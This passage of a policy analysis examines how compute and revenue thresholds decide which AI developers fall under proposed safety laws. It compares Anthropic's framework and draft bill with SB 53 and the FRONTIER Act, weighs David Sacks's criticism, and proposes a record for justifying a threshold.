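The way revenue and spending are counted also affects which companies a threshold covers. SB 53 counts all of a large developer's revenue, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. An industrial group that earns $10 billion a year, including $100 million from AI, and spends $800 million a year on AI research would be a large developer in California if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but it would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act adds up AI spending over a rolling 36 months, which reduces the effect of one unusual year. A laboratory that spends $400 million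 every year would reach that bill's $1 billion threshold within three years but would never reach Anthropic's, which applies to a single year's spending.

Once a company qualifies under Anthropic's clause, its six-monthly risk report must describe all the models it offers to outsiders, including those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This moves the framework partway towards regulating companies rather than individual models. It also reduces the distillation problem, because the small distilled models a large developer offers still appear in its report.

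Anthropic expects the compute threshold to become outdated. It says that training a dangerous model may come to require fewer FLOP, in which case a capability threshold may make sense. Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. But reviewing the number is a weaker power than changing it, and the framework says only that agency rulemaking could "potentially" play a broader role, with safeguards against too much discretion.

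### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump on AI, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

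He returned to the point on 30 November, after Amodei published his proposals for federal law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the leading models' roughly 10^27 FLOP. He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay for rules designed for the largest companies, which could absorb the cost more easily.

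Whether this is right depends on whether the bill has a size test, which neither news report mentions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the test as part of the June framework but doesn't say whether the bill kept it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that the bill kept the test. If so, an independent developer without a large income or budget is exempt however much compute it uses, and the objection is much weaker. "Eventually" could still be right, because more companies will earn $500 million from AI as the market grows, but they won't be small by then. If the draft dropped the size test, Sacks has a strong case, since Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the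 end of 2028.

His figure for the frontier is less certain. As of September, Epoch AI knew of no training run as large as 10^27, though an undisclosed one may exist. If Anthropic is right about its own models, some frontier models used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold. A threshold near 10^27 would exempt them along with the startups.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the closest thing to an official reply from the company. He called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language and answered what he saw as the four main criticisms: the bill's override of state laws, the court procedure for blocking a model, the high bar of deaths and damage, and the lack of changes after the summer's incidents. He did not include the 10^25 line among them. A year earlier, Sacks had made the more general charge that Anthropic was using regulation to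 harm startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Supporters of stricter regulation also criticized the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it reasonable overall but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that officials' rulemaking power is "very strong" in that act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. This difference matters more in the long term than whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26, since Anthropic expects in its own framework that the compute figure will become outdated.

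Each side's position fits its interests. Venture capitalists profit from startups, so Sacks has a reason to want them exempt, and he has also opposed slowing the industry down. But 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reports that in September he supported limited transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of AI companies.

Anthropic will fall under almost any frontier law, so it benefits if its rivals have to follow the same rules. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The size test is evidence against the suspicion that it wants to burden startups. Its interest in limiting officials' discretion is clearer. The government forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June, and Bullock pointed out that a president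 who disliked a particular company could abuse broad powers. That fear is legitimate, but weak rulemaking powers also make an outdated threshold harder to fix.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had argued in August against a fixed number. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly in consultation with companies. The think tank takes both kinds of error seriously, but its plan would give companies influence over whom the law covers, and they know more about their models than the officials do.

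The think tank wants the definition to track dangerous capabilities and the category to stay relatively small. These aims are compatible while only a few companies can build dangerous models, but they conflict once fifty can. An agency would then have to either include all fifty or raise the threshold so far that it excludes some dangerous models. Congress would have to tell the agency which aim comes first.

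Sacks and Anthropic disagree about what the threshold is for, so no measurement of compute could settle their dispute. Anthropic bases its threshold on the compute it believes a potentially dangerous model needs, and for that purpose the distance to the largest training run doesn't matter. Sacks uses the threshold to define the leading companies, and 10^25 is too low for that.

### What to write down when adopting the number

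A legislature can prevent some of this confusion by publishing a short record with the number. Take a line of 10^25 FLOP with Anthropic's size test. Its record might read as follows:

- **Purpose:** to find models from large developers that could give a novice substantial help with a biological attack. The line is not meant to cover a fixed number of companies.
- **Data:** the models tested, the dates, the testers, and the compute estimate for each model with its margin of error.
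- **Known weaknesses:** the line misses efficient models and dangerous models from small firms, and better training methods will make it too high.
- **Finding that would lower it:** two independent evaluators show that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP gives as much help as a named reference model. The agency must then propose a new line within 90 days.
- **Finding that would raise it:** tests of enough models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP find none that gives such help.

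A stated purpose would have let the states that copied 10^26 check whether the figure still served that purpose. Anthropic's scope provisions give a purpose, but they cite no measurements to support setting the threshold at 10^25.

The record should also include how many models count as "enough". If testers examine n models and find none dangerous, they can be about 95% confident that the true share of dangerous models is below 3/n. After 30 such results, the share could still be as high as 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300. Even these figures assume that the models are independent, but many come from the same few families. One well-confirmed dangerous model below the threshold is enough to justify lowering it, but a legislature may have to wait years for the evidence to raise it safely.
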